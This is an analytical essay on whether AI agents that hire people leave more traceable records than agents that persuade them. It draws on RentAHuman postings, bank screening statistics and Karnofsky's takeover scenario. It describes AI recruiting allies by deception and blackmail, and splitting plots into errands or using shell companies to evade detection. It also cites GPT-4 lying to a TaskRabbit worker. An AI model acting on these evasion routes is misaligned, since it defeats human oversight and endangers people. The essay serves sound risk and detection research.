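# Is bought influence easier to detect and trace than persuasion?

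## The claim, and what detecting and tracing mean

Bought influence means getting people to act by paying them, with a wage, fee, gift or bribe. Persuasion means getting them to act by changing what they believe or want, without payment. People have long used both, sometimes in secret, and banks, police forces and counterintelligence services have long tried to uncover the secret uses. AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account) can now do both. If an AI agent used people for a hidden purpose, somebody would have to notice and then work out who or what was behind it. It is an open question whether this would be easier if the agent paid people than if it persuaded them, and the answer affects how seriously to take some scenarios in which AI systems seize power.

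An AI agent could recruit a stranger to deliver a package by posting a paid job on an online marketplace, or by writing to her and persuading her to do it as a favour. An investigator could later ask the marketplace which account posted the paid job, and ask the payment firm where the fee came from. If the delivery was a favour, the investigator would have to rely on the stranger's memory and on the messages, if she or her email provider kept them.

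Both versions have real counterparts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes a job posted on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. An agent account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to bring a particular item to a particular person at a set place and time in Barcelona. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) apparently quotes the same posting. The item was a cold Pepsi, and the recipient was the agent's own user, David, at the door of Soho House.

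The favour has a counterpart from June 2025. Four AI agents in AI Village, a project that lets AI models pursue goals in public view, set out to gather an audience for a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, 23 people came to a San Francisco park. *PRIMARY HOPE* describes the event from the view of Larissa Schiavo, a stranger who agreed to host it, apparently without a fee. She went to the park with a laptop and a satellite internet kit although the agents had never confirmed, and she received their slides 22 minutes before the start.

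That event is easy to reconstruct only because the project keeps public logs. The dated log at AI Digest, which hosts the project, records a staff member telling the agents to give up on venues and pick a public park. When the agents later emailed strangers, the programmer Simon Willison could reproduce the screen on which the model GPT-5.2 prepared an unsolicited thank-you note to a training organisation. An operator with something to hide would not publish such logs, and an investigator would have only the email the stranger received.

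### The sceptical claim

Someone who doubts AI takeover scenarios can use the paid delivery to argue that paying people is easier to detect and trace than persuading them. In its strongest form, the argument starts with the fact that money a stranger can readily spend passes at some point through a bank, a card network, an exchange or a payment platform. The law requires such firms to establish who a customer is before opening an account (a know-your-customer check, or KYC) and to keep records of what the customer does. The record therefore exists before anyone suspects anything, and the firm that holds it has no stake in the plot. The payer can avoid creating it only by leaving the regulated system, where money is less useful to the recipient. The payer's problem grows with the plot, since every new recruit expects a fee. Talk passes through no firm with a comparable duty. A messaging service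 may hold the conversation, but it usually doesn't have to find out who its user is. So an AI system that had to work through people would do better to talk than to pay, and if it were no more persuasive than an ordinary person, it would often have to resort to payments that would expose it.

This argument has no single author. Peter Denton (2025) makes a good case for the half about money in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives his views, not the Bank's. Denton calls financial activity "concentrated, detectable, and excludable", meaning that a small number of firms handle most of it and can both see a transaction and refuse it. He argues that enforcement need not be perfect as long as it creates enough friction. He expects cryptocurrency to weaken this less than one might fear, because most hiring and purchasing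 still happens in the regulated system and the points where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money can still be monitored. Denton reasons from how institutions are built. He gives no figure for how often these firms notice anything, and he does not compare money with persuasion.

On persuasion, Lukasz Olejnik imagines a local candidate's AI system chatting with voters and adjusting its case on housing to what each of them cares about. He writes that the whole operation could run on a laptop and leave no clear attribution trail. This is also a scenario, and nobody has measured it.

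John William Davis, a former counterintelligence officer, makes the whole comparison for spies in ClearanceJobs' *The Hardest Spy to Capture Isn’t the One Motivated by Money* (2021). He argues that spies who believe in the cause are the hardest to catch, because no money changes hands and investigators lose one of their most productive leads. His examples include Kim Philby, who served the Soviet Union, and Ana Montes, who served Cuba. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he doesn't measure how long believers lasted compared with paid agents. Davis also says that two trails usually give a spy away, the payments and the contact with the handler. Conviction removes only the payments, and an AI agent that recruits by email would still have to contact people.

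### Why takeover arguments depend on it

Some arguments that AI could take over assume superhuman powers of persuasion, so a reader who doubts those powers can reject the arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes an argument without that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are for some reason trying to overthrow humanity together, and asks whether they could. His argument relies mainly on how many of them there could be. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never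 becomes smarter than a human.

People can switch off the servers the copies run on, so the copies need property of their own, and for that they need human allies. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. The AI systems give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies then rent servers and acquire a site in their own names. Because the site would officially be human property, he writes, it could be "very hard for authorities to detect and respond to the danger". If only a few AI systems were involved, the operation might look like some people renting servers to run trading strategies. He says these details are speculative and meant as examples.

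Karnofsky's list doesn't include wages, although instructions for making a lot of money come close to a fee. His operation would still use the financial system even if it recruited allies by persuasion. An ally who joins out of conviction still signs a lease and pays for servers, and the Cold Takes essay allows for AI systems that sign contracts and wire funds themselves. The bank has records of these transactions, but they are of little use because nothing in them looks irregular. The customer is a real person who passes the identity check, and the lease is an ordinary lease. Denton holds that AI systems without financial access could not act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. Karnofsky's allies are a way around that, since they have their own accounts. But they might also talk, and the more allies an operation needs, the more people have to keep quiet.

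Other risks also depend on people. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the site of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls an AI system's influence over a person a critical point on the way to loss of control, or to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leaving the developer's servers. The speaker adds that the causal links are not yet well understood.

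### Detection, tracing and attribution

Detection is noticing that covert influence is happening. A proxy is the person the influence works through, who acts for someone else, knowingly or not. The controller is the person, organisation or AI system the proxy actually acts for. Tracing is following the records from the proxy back to the controller. Attribution is establishing who or what the controller is, including whether it is an AI system. An investigation can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

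Detection can fail even when the records are complete. Krook imagines an agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands and hires a different person for each. One rents storage space, another buys a backpack, and another buys tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and each payment leaves a record, but no single record looks suspicious. A commenter under Krook's online summary, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, doubts that this would work often. Human criminals can also hire unwitting helpers, the commenter says, and this isn't a huge problem because some of the helpers usually realise what they are part of. Another commenter thinks an AI system could hardly plan to hide the purpose from its recruits without first reasoning about why it had to. If so, a developer who keeps and reads the model's reasoning has a chance to notice the plan before the model sends any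 money or messages, whether it means to pay people or persuade them. Nobody in the exchange offers data, and the disagreement over how much hired people would guess remains unresolved.

In other cases, the activity is easy to detect but can be traced only a short way. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account on RentAHuman that had posted 20 jobs, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, under three display names, one of them "Claude". The pace revealed the automation, but using public data they could trace it only to an account number. The platform, or a court with power over it, might be able to trace it further.

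Even if it did, attribution could still fail, as the Pepsi job shows. The job came in through a channel for AI software, and the posting even gives a first name, yet Mehta and Deshkumar say they cannot definitively rule out a human operator behind such a session. The platform's field for the type of poster doesn't help, because it reads "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs they collected, including all 99 that came in through software channels. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the same difficulty in contract law, where an AI agent has no legal identity, so the other party to the deal might be the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, from a firm that sells tracing software, says investigators need to find out who delegated authority to the agent, who controls the infrastructure and who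 gains.

With persuasion, the difficulty can be detection rather than tracing. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him. He got over the wall of a royal residence with a crossbow before he was arrested. According to Krook, the sentencing judge counted the chatbot's words among the reasons for the crime. Nobody had given the chatbot that aim, so this was not covert influence by a controller. A record of the conversation remained and could easily be traced to a known product, but apparently no one was alerted in time.

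Attribution is a factual question, separate from legal responsibility. Krook argues that when an agent goes beyond its instructions and organises a crime, there may be nobody to convict, because the user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the AI system has no legal personality. The sceptical commenter replies that the user would almost certainly face civil liability and might face a charge of criminal negligence. Whoever is right, investigators could know exactly which system ran an operation, and shut it down, without anyone standing trial.

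### What it takes to stop an operation

Put in order, these steps give a way to compare the two routes:

chance of stopping an operation = chance that a record exists × chance that someone notices it × chance that it leads to the controller × chance that this happens in time

"Record" has a broad meaning here. It includes an email in an inbox and the memory of a recruit who could be questioned. A narrower definition would guarantee that persuasion left almost no record. "Leading to the controller" covers both tracing and attribution.

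Each chance after the first is conditional on the ones before it. The chance of noticing applies only to records that exist, and the chance of reaching the controller applies only to records that someone has noticed. Crime statistics based on court cases therefore include only cases that somebody noticed. Careless operators are probably over-represented among them, so a high tracing rate in those cases is weak evidence about how often careful operators are traced.

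Because the chances multiply, the overall chance can never be higher than the lowest of them. A payment system that records everything stops nothing if nobody looks at the records. The sceptical claim is strongest on whether a record exists, and identity checks give it some support on who the controller is. Splitting a job into innocent-looking errands lowers the chance that anyone notices. Shell companies (registered companies with no real operations), mixers (services that pool cryptocurrency so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to match) and ordinary-looking firms run by AI agents lower the chance that the record leads to the controller. An inquiry that takes years may support a prosecution but come too late to stop an operation that needs only a few months.

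To show that payment is the more exposed route, the sceptic needs its product to be higher than persuasion's. To take any comfort from that about takeover, the sceptic also needs the product to be high in absolute terms, because an operation could easily be more exposed when it pays than when it persuades and still go unnoticed both ways.

Money has one advantage that falls outside this scheme, which is that a bank can refuse a payment without knowing who is behind it. Denton's proposals, which include registering the wallets that AI agents control and capping what they spend, rely on this. But a rule about agents' accounts works only if the bank can tell an agent's account from a person's, and the allies Karnofsky describes would pay from their own accounts.

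## What records a hired task leaves

RentAHuman, the marketplace where "Clawdia" ordered the Pepsi, is a convenient place to see what records a hire leaves because anyone can read its postings. According to its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the client sets the task, the location and the proof required, then picks a worker or lets an AI agent pick one. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the client reviews the proof, approves the work and releases the money.

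### From posting to payout

Anyone posting a task first needs an account. People log in through a browser, while software connects with a key that the platform issues or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI agents to outside services. The platform gives each account an identifier but may know little about the person behind it. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*, the terms of use make the client responsible for what its agent does and for paying the people the agent recruits. But those terms don't help an investigator identify a client who signed up with a throwaway email address.

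The task text is the most publicly accessible record. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded their 303 postings without logging in, and 33 of them contained links to outside sites. One automated system, GroundAssist, had workers phone an organisation and submit the answers to a web address. Some of its postings gave an address that points back to whatever computer opens it, which is useless to a worker at home and a strong sign that a program wrote the posting. Others gave addresses that ran through the hosting firm Cloudflare, which gives an investigator one more company to ask, though a careful poster would leave out both kinds of address.

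The platform's software interface includes a messaging function, according to the directory API Evangelist, so messages between the poster and applicants can stay on the platform. If they move elsewhere, the platform has a record only of the invitation to leave. A screening rule for contact or payment off the platform matched 18 of the 303 postings, including some that sent workers to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat.

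The client can fund the escrow by card or in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose price is tied to the dollar. A card payment leads to a bank that has checked its customer's identity, while a USDC transfer leads to a wallet address on a public ledger, without a name. Only 13 of the 303 postings set their price in cryptocurrency. The worker withdraws the money through the payment firm Stripe. Clubic reports that the client pays an 18% fee on top of the job's price.

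When a platform uses escrow, the client pays into escrow and the platform pays the worker. An investigator who starts from the worker's bank account would therefore reach the platform or its payment firm first, and would need their records to trace the payment to the client.

Workers usually prove they did a task with a photo or video, which may record the time and place. One posting under the name "Claude" asked for photographs with the GPS data intact. If the poster is an AI agent, there may also be a log of what the agent did. Krook cites a case between *The New York Times* and Microsoft as precedent for court orders to keep chat logs. He also points out that someone can run an open model without a user account, in which case no developer has a log to keep.

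| Record | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Poster's account | The platform | Anyone can see the identifier and display name; only the platform sees the login details |
| Task text | The platform | Anyone, until the poster or the platform removes it |
| Messages | The platform, or a messaging service | The two sides, and the firm if it can read its users' messages |
| Escrow deposit | The platform and the card firms, or a public ledger | Those firms; on a ledger, anyone, but without names |
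| Payout | The platform, the payment firm and the worker's bank | Those firms and the worker |
| Proof of work | The worker, the poster and usually the platform | The same |
| Agent's log | The agent's operator or the model's developer | The same |

An outsider who does not yet suspect anything can read the task text and perhaps a ledger entry. Police can demand most of the other records, but they need a reason to ask.

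Sometimes a hired task leaves no payment record. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, then followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid, so it gained a follower by promising money, and no bank or payment firm had a record of the exchange. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no worker assigned to them. They tried it only once, though, and a poster can close a job for other reasons.

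### Who is doing the hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar collected the postings on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch. The start of an account's identifier depends on how the poster connects. By this measure, 204 postings came through a browser. The other 99 (32.7%), which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic, came through a platform key (52) or MCP (47). They conclude that the server assigns the identifier based on the type of login, so a poster cannot simply choose a different one. Nearly every posting was labelled "human", so workers could not tell from the label how the poster had connected.

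Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on posting by software, because a program that operates a browser looks like a person. They do not equate posting by software with autonomous AI, since a person can use a key directly or approve each step that an agent takes. They also found that 41.8% of programmatic postings followed the previous one within a minute, against 16.7% of those from browsers, and that many titles were near-copies of each other. A simple script could produce both patterns without any AI. An account called "Cursor Agent" is more suggestive of autonomous AI. It posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and Mehta and Deshkumar think the programmer using the editor may not have known.

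Few of these jobs led to a hire. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that the site's own counters showed 164,457 people available for hire and 81 AI agents posting jobs in its first days. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to earn money on the site and made nothing. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) describes a $40 job collecting a package in San Francisco that nobody had completed for days. It also cites Gizmodo's finding that only a fraction of the registered workers had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed at the time to be paid.

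The postings fit these accounts, since few of the places they offered were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share filled at 0.8% of 12,049 places, but another of their totals, 295 filled places, would make it 2.4%.

By autumn the site was busier, but most of its clients still seem to have been people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports an analysis of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, in which 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told the newspaper that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (iProfesional, 2026), which retells the same reporting, says that none of four workers had been hired by an AI. The home page now claims more than 787,000 profiles, but, as Clubic notes,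 the site's counter does not show how many people have been paid.

The share of listings labelled "human" was 87%, down from 99% in February. YeckehZaare warns that the user or the platform sets the label and that nothing in the public data can confirm it. The drop may reflect more hiring by AI, or posters may simply have started to fill in the field. Anyone with something to hide would choose "human" anyway, so the identifier that the server assigns is far more useful for tracing than the label.

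A record can look accurate and still prove little, as one job in Pérez Colomé's article shows. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the platform.

### What seven simple rules caught

A platform could itself check the task texts for abuse. To test how well this might work, two coders separately labelled all 303 postings as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

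| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay offered |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others to use | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for someone under their identity | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the spot | 12 | $10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
| Getting hold of one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

Mehta and Deshkumar's summary gives a median of $25 per worker for the whole site, excluding two joke postings that offered about a million dollars. Most of the abusive jobs offered less. These amounts are also only offers, and few led to a payment.

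Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven rules to flag postings with wording about creating accounts, shared logins, contact or payment off the platform, login codes, confidentiality or impersonation, many places at a low price, and paid follows on social media. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which the coders had judged abusive. The rule about many places at a low price produced the one false alarm and also the most correct hits, 34.

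This result is very good, probably too good. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after they had finished the labels, which they present as a protection against circularity. This order does keep the rules from shaping the labels, but it also means that they knew which postings the rules had to catch, and they never tested the rules on new ones. The labels were not quite final either. The rules caught two postings that one coder had considered borderline, and after a discussion both were counted as abusive. If they had not been, the score would be 49 correct and three false alarms.

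The six classes cover at most 35 of the 51 abusive postings, and perhaps only 33, because two postings belong to two classes each. Mehta and Deshkumar do not explain what was wrong with the remaining postings, of which there are at least 16.

There is a similar problem with the agreement between the coders. Mehta and Deshkumar put it at 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also report 24 disagreements, or 7.9% of the postings. The formula is

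kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two coders disagreed so rarely that they must have said "yes" about equally often, and chance alone would then make them disagree at most about half the time. So kappa could not be higher than about 0.84. If each coder called one posting in six abusive, which is roughly the final share, kappa would be about 0.7, which is still decent agreement but lower than claimed.

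What counts as abuse also matters. The coders labelled the Pepsi delivery security-relevant, and Mehta and Deshkumar say that every posting with that label triggered at least one rule. It's hard to see which of the seven rules would catch a request for one person to bring one cold drink. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings came from GroundAssist, whose workers phoned a public library. An automated system that checks opening hours could be gathering information for an attack or updating a directory. If it is updating a directory, a rule that flags the posting has raised a false alarm, however the coders labelled it.

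What I would expect to survive all this is a modest claim, that cheap rules can find abuse when the poster describes it openly.

Mehta and Deshkumar make no larger claim about careful posters, who could reword a request, keep the conversation on the platform, or split a large job into small ones. In February, nobody seems to have been applying even simple rules. A posting that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its whole run, although the record was complete and public. A small site can easily handle one false alarm in 303, but the same rate would be hard to manage across a bank's payments.

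### The worker as witness

A hired worker is both a proxy and a witness. She knows her instructions, where she went and whom she met, and she can go to the police on her own initiative. She is also easy to find, because the payment firm has her details. In a case Krook considers, the user hides behind a shell company or software that masks the connection, and the worker may be the only person anyone can identify.

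Her evidence could also matter for attribution. Krook imagines an agent that tells a worker its user asked for one thing but the agent has decided to request another. If the user's logs were unavailable, that message might be the only sign that the plan was the agent's own.

But a witness can only report what she has noticed. If an agent splits a crime into legal errands, as in Krook's terrorism example, none of the workers has anything to report. English law calls such a worker an innocent agent and does not treat her as guilty. A worker who suspected something but chose not to ask may be less protected legally, and Krook expects the police to feel some pressure to hold workers responsible when they cannot find anyone else. A worker who feels guilty therefore has a reason to keep quiet.

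Splitting a job into smaller tasks would not look strange in itself. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which relays a CNBC report, describes Duckbill, a company that lets developers connect their software to a network of human workers and routinely splits tasks into smaller ones that people can do reliably. A platform that flagged every fragment of a larger job as suspicious would therefore flag ordinary business too.

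Workers also seem willing to take jobs without knowing the purpose. Pérez Colomé found a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, and someone did the job. Nothing suggests that it was sinister, but the worker could tell an investigator only that the job was odd, not what it was for.

Even openly dubious jobs drew applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar describe one client who wanted an engineer to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A related posting from the same client drew 72 applications, and the request for help with login codes drew 79. Applying takes very little effort, and some applicants may have been curious or may have also reported the posting. Still, these figures weaken the hope that workers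 will generally refuse jobs that look wrong.

A worker who asks questions may get a false answer. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

Once the harm is visible, a worker who thought nothing of an errand may recognise it in the news, and what she tells the police then leads them to a task text, a client account and a payment. Each extra task adds another worker who might come forward and another set of records. If one account posted all the tasks, the platform can link them in minutes. If the agent spread them over several accounts and platforms, somebody has to work out that they are connected, and no single firm holds the records needed to do that. Splitting a plan into tasks therefore protects it best before it is carried out, when stopping it would do the most good.

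### People recruited for sabotage

Since 2022, European governments have accused Russia of using messaging apps to recruit people for arson, vandalism and other sabotage, often for modest sums. This is the closest human parallel to an AI agent hiring workers, as the recruits may never meet the person who gives them instructions.

In March 2024, men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held goods bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had arranged the attack by messaging a Telegram account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He and an associate, Jake Reeves, found others to carry it out. In 2025 a London court jailed Earl, Reeves and four other men, but whoever ran the account did not stand trial with them.

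Investigators caught the recruits and the local organiser and identified the organisation behind the attack, but they did not bring the controller to court. Messages were at least as important here as money, because the Telegram conversation connected Earl to Wagner.

One case cannot show how often recruits or organisers are caught. Even a long list of convictions would make recruits look easier to catch than they are, because it would leave out those who were never identified. A warehouse fire also brings in the police at once, whereas taking a photograph or delivering a package does not. Earl knew he was arranging a crime, so his messages were incriminating as soon as anyone read them. Someone who had only rented a van for an unexplained client would have had much less evidence on her phone.

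## How banks screen payments and how much they catch

The rental fee for that van would normally pass through a bank or payment firm, which the law requires to watch for suspicious payments. Hopes of detecting paid recruitment before it does harm depend largely on this duty. But these firms mainly look for signs of money laundering, and a small wage shows few of them.

### From the identity check to the investigation

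Screening starts before the first payment. A bank must identify a new customer and, if the customer is a company, its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. According to the OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), a study of how bribery cases come to light, this stage also involves understanding the customer's business well enough to judge the risks. A client who hires through a marketplace passes if his papers are genuine, or if he uses the name of someone whose papers are. The worker he hires passes because she gives her real identity, and her bank doesn't check the client because he isn't its customer.

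Once the account is open, software compares each payment with rules and with the customer's past behaviour. Some rules are thresholds. US firms must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. The software also checks for suspicious patterns. In August 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury office that receives these reports, published an analysis of payments linked to human smuggling. The warning signs included senders and recipients with no verifiable relationship, transfers along common migration routes, and a lot of cash near the border. In a French case that the OECD describes, a private account suddenly received several unexplained transfers of €100,000.

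A wage from RentAHuman shows none of these signs. The median offer was $25, the money isn't cash, and the payout carries the marketplace's name, which explains why a stranger is paying. The worker's bank also can't see the job posting, and the rules Mehta and Deshkumar tested relied on the posting's wording, price and number of places.

If the software raises an alarm, a bank analyst reviews the account's history and may ask the customer for an explanation. In one Swiss case, a foreign public works company received several large payments. When the bank asked about them, the company produced contracts for a gas pipeline. The Swiss financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives banks' reports, checked with its counterpart abroad and found that the contracts were forged and nobody was building a pipeline. Someone who hires a courier wouldn't need forged documents to explain the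 payment, because the delivery is real.

An analyst who finds no innocent explanation files a suspicious activity report. US rules have long required banks to report only activity of $5,000 or more, and many money transmitters $2,000 or more, generally within 30 days of noticing it. Firms may report smaller sums, and money transmitters report smaller sums than banks do. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that banks filed about 3% of the reports in the smuggling analysis but accounted for 61% of the money, so the average report from other firms involved about a fiftieth as much as the average bank report. Even so, it would be odd to report a single $25 fee. A client who paid for 200 such jobs would reach $5,000, but his bank would only see a customer spending money at a marketplace.

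The report then goes into a database. Investigators can search the database for a name they already have, and the financial intelligence unit can look for patterns and pass on what it finds. Most reports are not followed up until one of these searches finds them.

### Forty false alarms for each true one

Suppose a payment firm could read the postings and had rules as good as the seven that Mehta and Deshkumar tried. Those rules raised one false alarm among the 252 postings that the coders considered harmless, a rate of 0.4%. (Mehta and Deshkumar give 0.3% because they divide by all 303 postings.) Suppose also that 1 task in 10,000 is harmful and that the rules catch every harmful task.

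A million tasks would then include 100 harmful ones, and all 100 would set off an alarm. Of the 999,900 harmless tasks, 0.4% would set one off too, which makes about 4,000. The firm's analysts would have to work through about 40 false alarms for each true one. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − p) ÷ (s × p)

where f is the false-alarm rate, p is the base rate (the share of all tasks that are harmful) and s is the share of harmful tasks that the rules catch. Here s is 1. If the rules caught only half of the harmful tasks, there would be 80 false alarms for each true one.

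The rules produced so few false alarms per true one on RentAHuman because abuse was common there, at about one posting in six. In the table, only the base rate of abuse changes. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.4%, and the rules are assumed to catch every case.

| Harmful tasks | True alarms per million tasks | False alarms per million tasks | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 166,667 | 3,333 | 0.02 |
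| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3,960 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,996 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Nobody has measured the base rate of harmful tasks, and it depends on what the firm is looking for. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on the marketplace Freelancer.com, but that abuse involved work such as creating accounts and solving CAPTCHAs. Errands that serve a hidden plan to do serious harm must be far rarer. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, that range corresponds to between one and more than 200 false alarms for each true one.

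With forty false alarms for every true one, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would reach a true one after about seven hours. A bank would willingly pay for that to stop a terrorist attack. Higher volume makes this harder, because a firm that handled ten million tasks a day would have 40,000 false alarms daily.

The analyst also has to recognise the true alarm when she gets to it. A second check with the same 0.4% false-alarm rate, based on independent information, would cut the 40 false alarms to 0.16, leaving about six true alarms for every false one. Banks can sometimes make such a check, for instance by comparing an account's history with what the customer said about his business. For a $25 errand, there is usually nothing more to look up. The analyst could ring the worker, who may know no more than she does.

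### What happens to the reports

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions. FinCEN doesn't say what share of these reports led to anything, so the best evidence comes from the agencies that use them.

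The clearest numbers are for criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority. In 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, the database held at least one report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% of cases began with a report. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting rules, estimates that the investigators opened 2,631 cases, so roughly 300 would have begun with a report.

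Those 300 cases don't fully measure the usefulness of the 4.8 million reports, because another 463 agencies can search the same database and a single case can draw on hundreds of reports. The gap between 88.6% and 11.7% is more informative. Investigators who already have a suspect will usually find something about him in the database, but they seldom first identify a suspect there. The reports therefore seem to help more with tracing than with detection. Even the 88.6% slightly overstates their usefulness, because two thirds of the main suspects had a cash report, which firms file automatically.

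The FBI's figures show only whether an investigation and a report have a subject in common. This was the case for 47.6% of its active investigations into organised drug crime, 27.4% of those into public corruption and 15.1% of those into international terrorism, which is probably the closest of the three to a hidden plot that relies on small payments. The share across all active FBI investigations was about 15.4% in the 2023 fiscal year (regreport.info, 2024).

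Better figures may not exist. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether the reports were useful. Two years later GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track the results of US efforts against illicit finance. In an earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used the reports between 2015 and 2018, but many of them would have been looking up people they already suspected.

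EU countries received almost a million reports in 2014, and Europol, the EU's police agency, found that authorities investigated only around 10% of reports further. That share had hardly changed since 2006, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The figure is old, and it mostly reflects two countries, because more than 65% of the reports went to the UK and the Netherlands.

The estimated share of criminal money that authorities seize is lower still. Europol estimated that EU authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze well under 1% of laundered money, probably about 0.2%. Both estimates are more than ten years old, and both depend on totals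 that are hard to measure because criminals hide the money.

The seizure figures also measure how much money is recovered, not how much is detected. Police may notice a payment and never recover the money, and they can stop a plot without confiscating anything. If an AI system earned its money through honest work, the wages it pays might not be criminal proceeds. The figures are a reason to doubt that the screening system catches most of what it was built to catch, but they don't show how likely it is to catch a hidden employer.

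Authorities do much better when a victim complains quickly. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign counterparts to stop stolen money on its way abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year it received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds, and its partners froze half of that. These are unusual cases, since the victims knew they had lost money and could say where they had sent it. The banks already had records of the transfers, but the authorities learned from the complaints which ones to look at.

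### How bribery and workplace fraud come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly asks its members how the frauds they investigated were first detected. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and automated transaction monitoring no more than 5%.

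Employees gave 55% of the tips and customers gave 21%. Banks and other financial institutions gave 3%, so their tips exposed just over 1% of the frauds.

The typical fraud in the survey had gone on for 12 months before anyone discovered it, compared with about seven months for those found by automated monitoring. Software may be faster, or it may find the kinds of fraud that are easy to find early. The survey doesn't show how many frauds stay hidden, because respondents only report cases they investigated.

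Bribery resembles a hired task more closely, since both sides have agreed to the payment. The OECD notes that neither the payer nor the recipient of a bribe has any interest in disclosing it, and that there is rarely a direct victim to complain. Its 2017 study looked at 263 schemes to bribe foreign officials that had ended in sanctions since 1999. Reports of suspicious transactions exposed only six of them. Companies reported themselves in 59 cases, and whistleblowers exposed about 2%.

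The OECD could not establish the source for 55% of the schemes. Suspicious transaction reports were the source for only about 5% of the rest. The real share may be higher, because these reports are usually confidential and a court file may not mention them.

Switzerland shows that banks can do better. In 2016, 60% of the judicial proceedings it opened over bribery of foreign officials began with a report from its financial intelligence unit. This figure isn't directly comparable with the six schemes, because it counts proceedings opened rather than cases that ended in sanctions, and Swiss law defines the offence more broadly, but it is too large to dismiss. Swiss banks hold accounts for wealthy foreigners, and they must look especially closely at politicians and senior officials. A large deposit in a minister's account is an obvious thing to ask about, and ministers are much easier to list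 than people who might run errands for an AI system.

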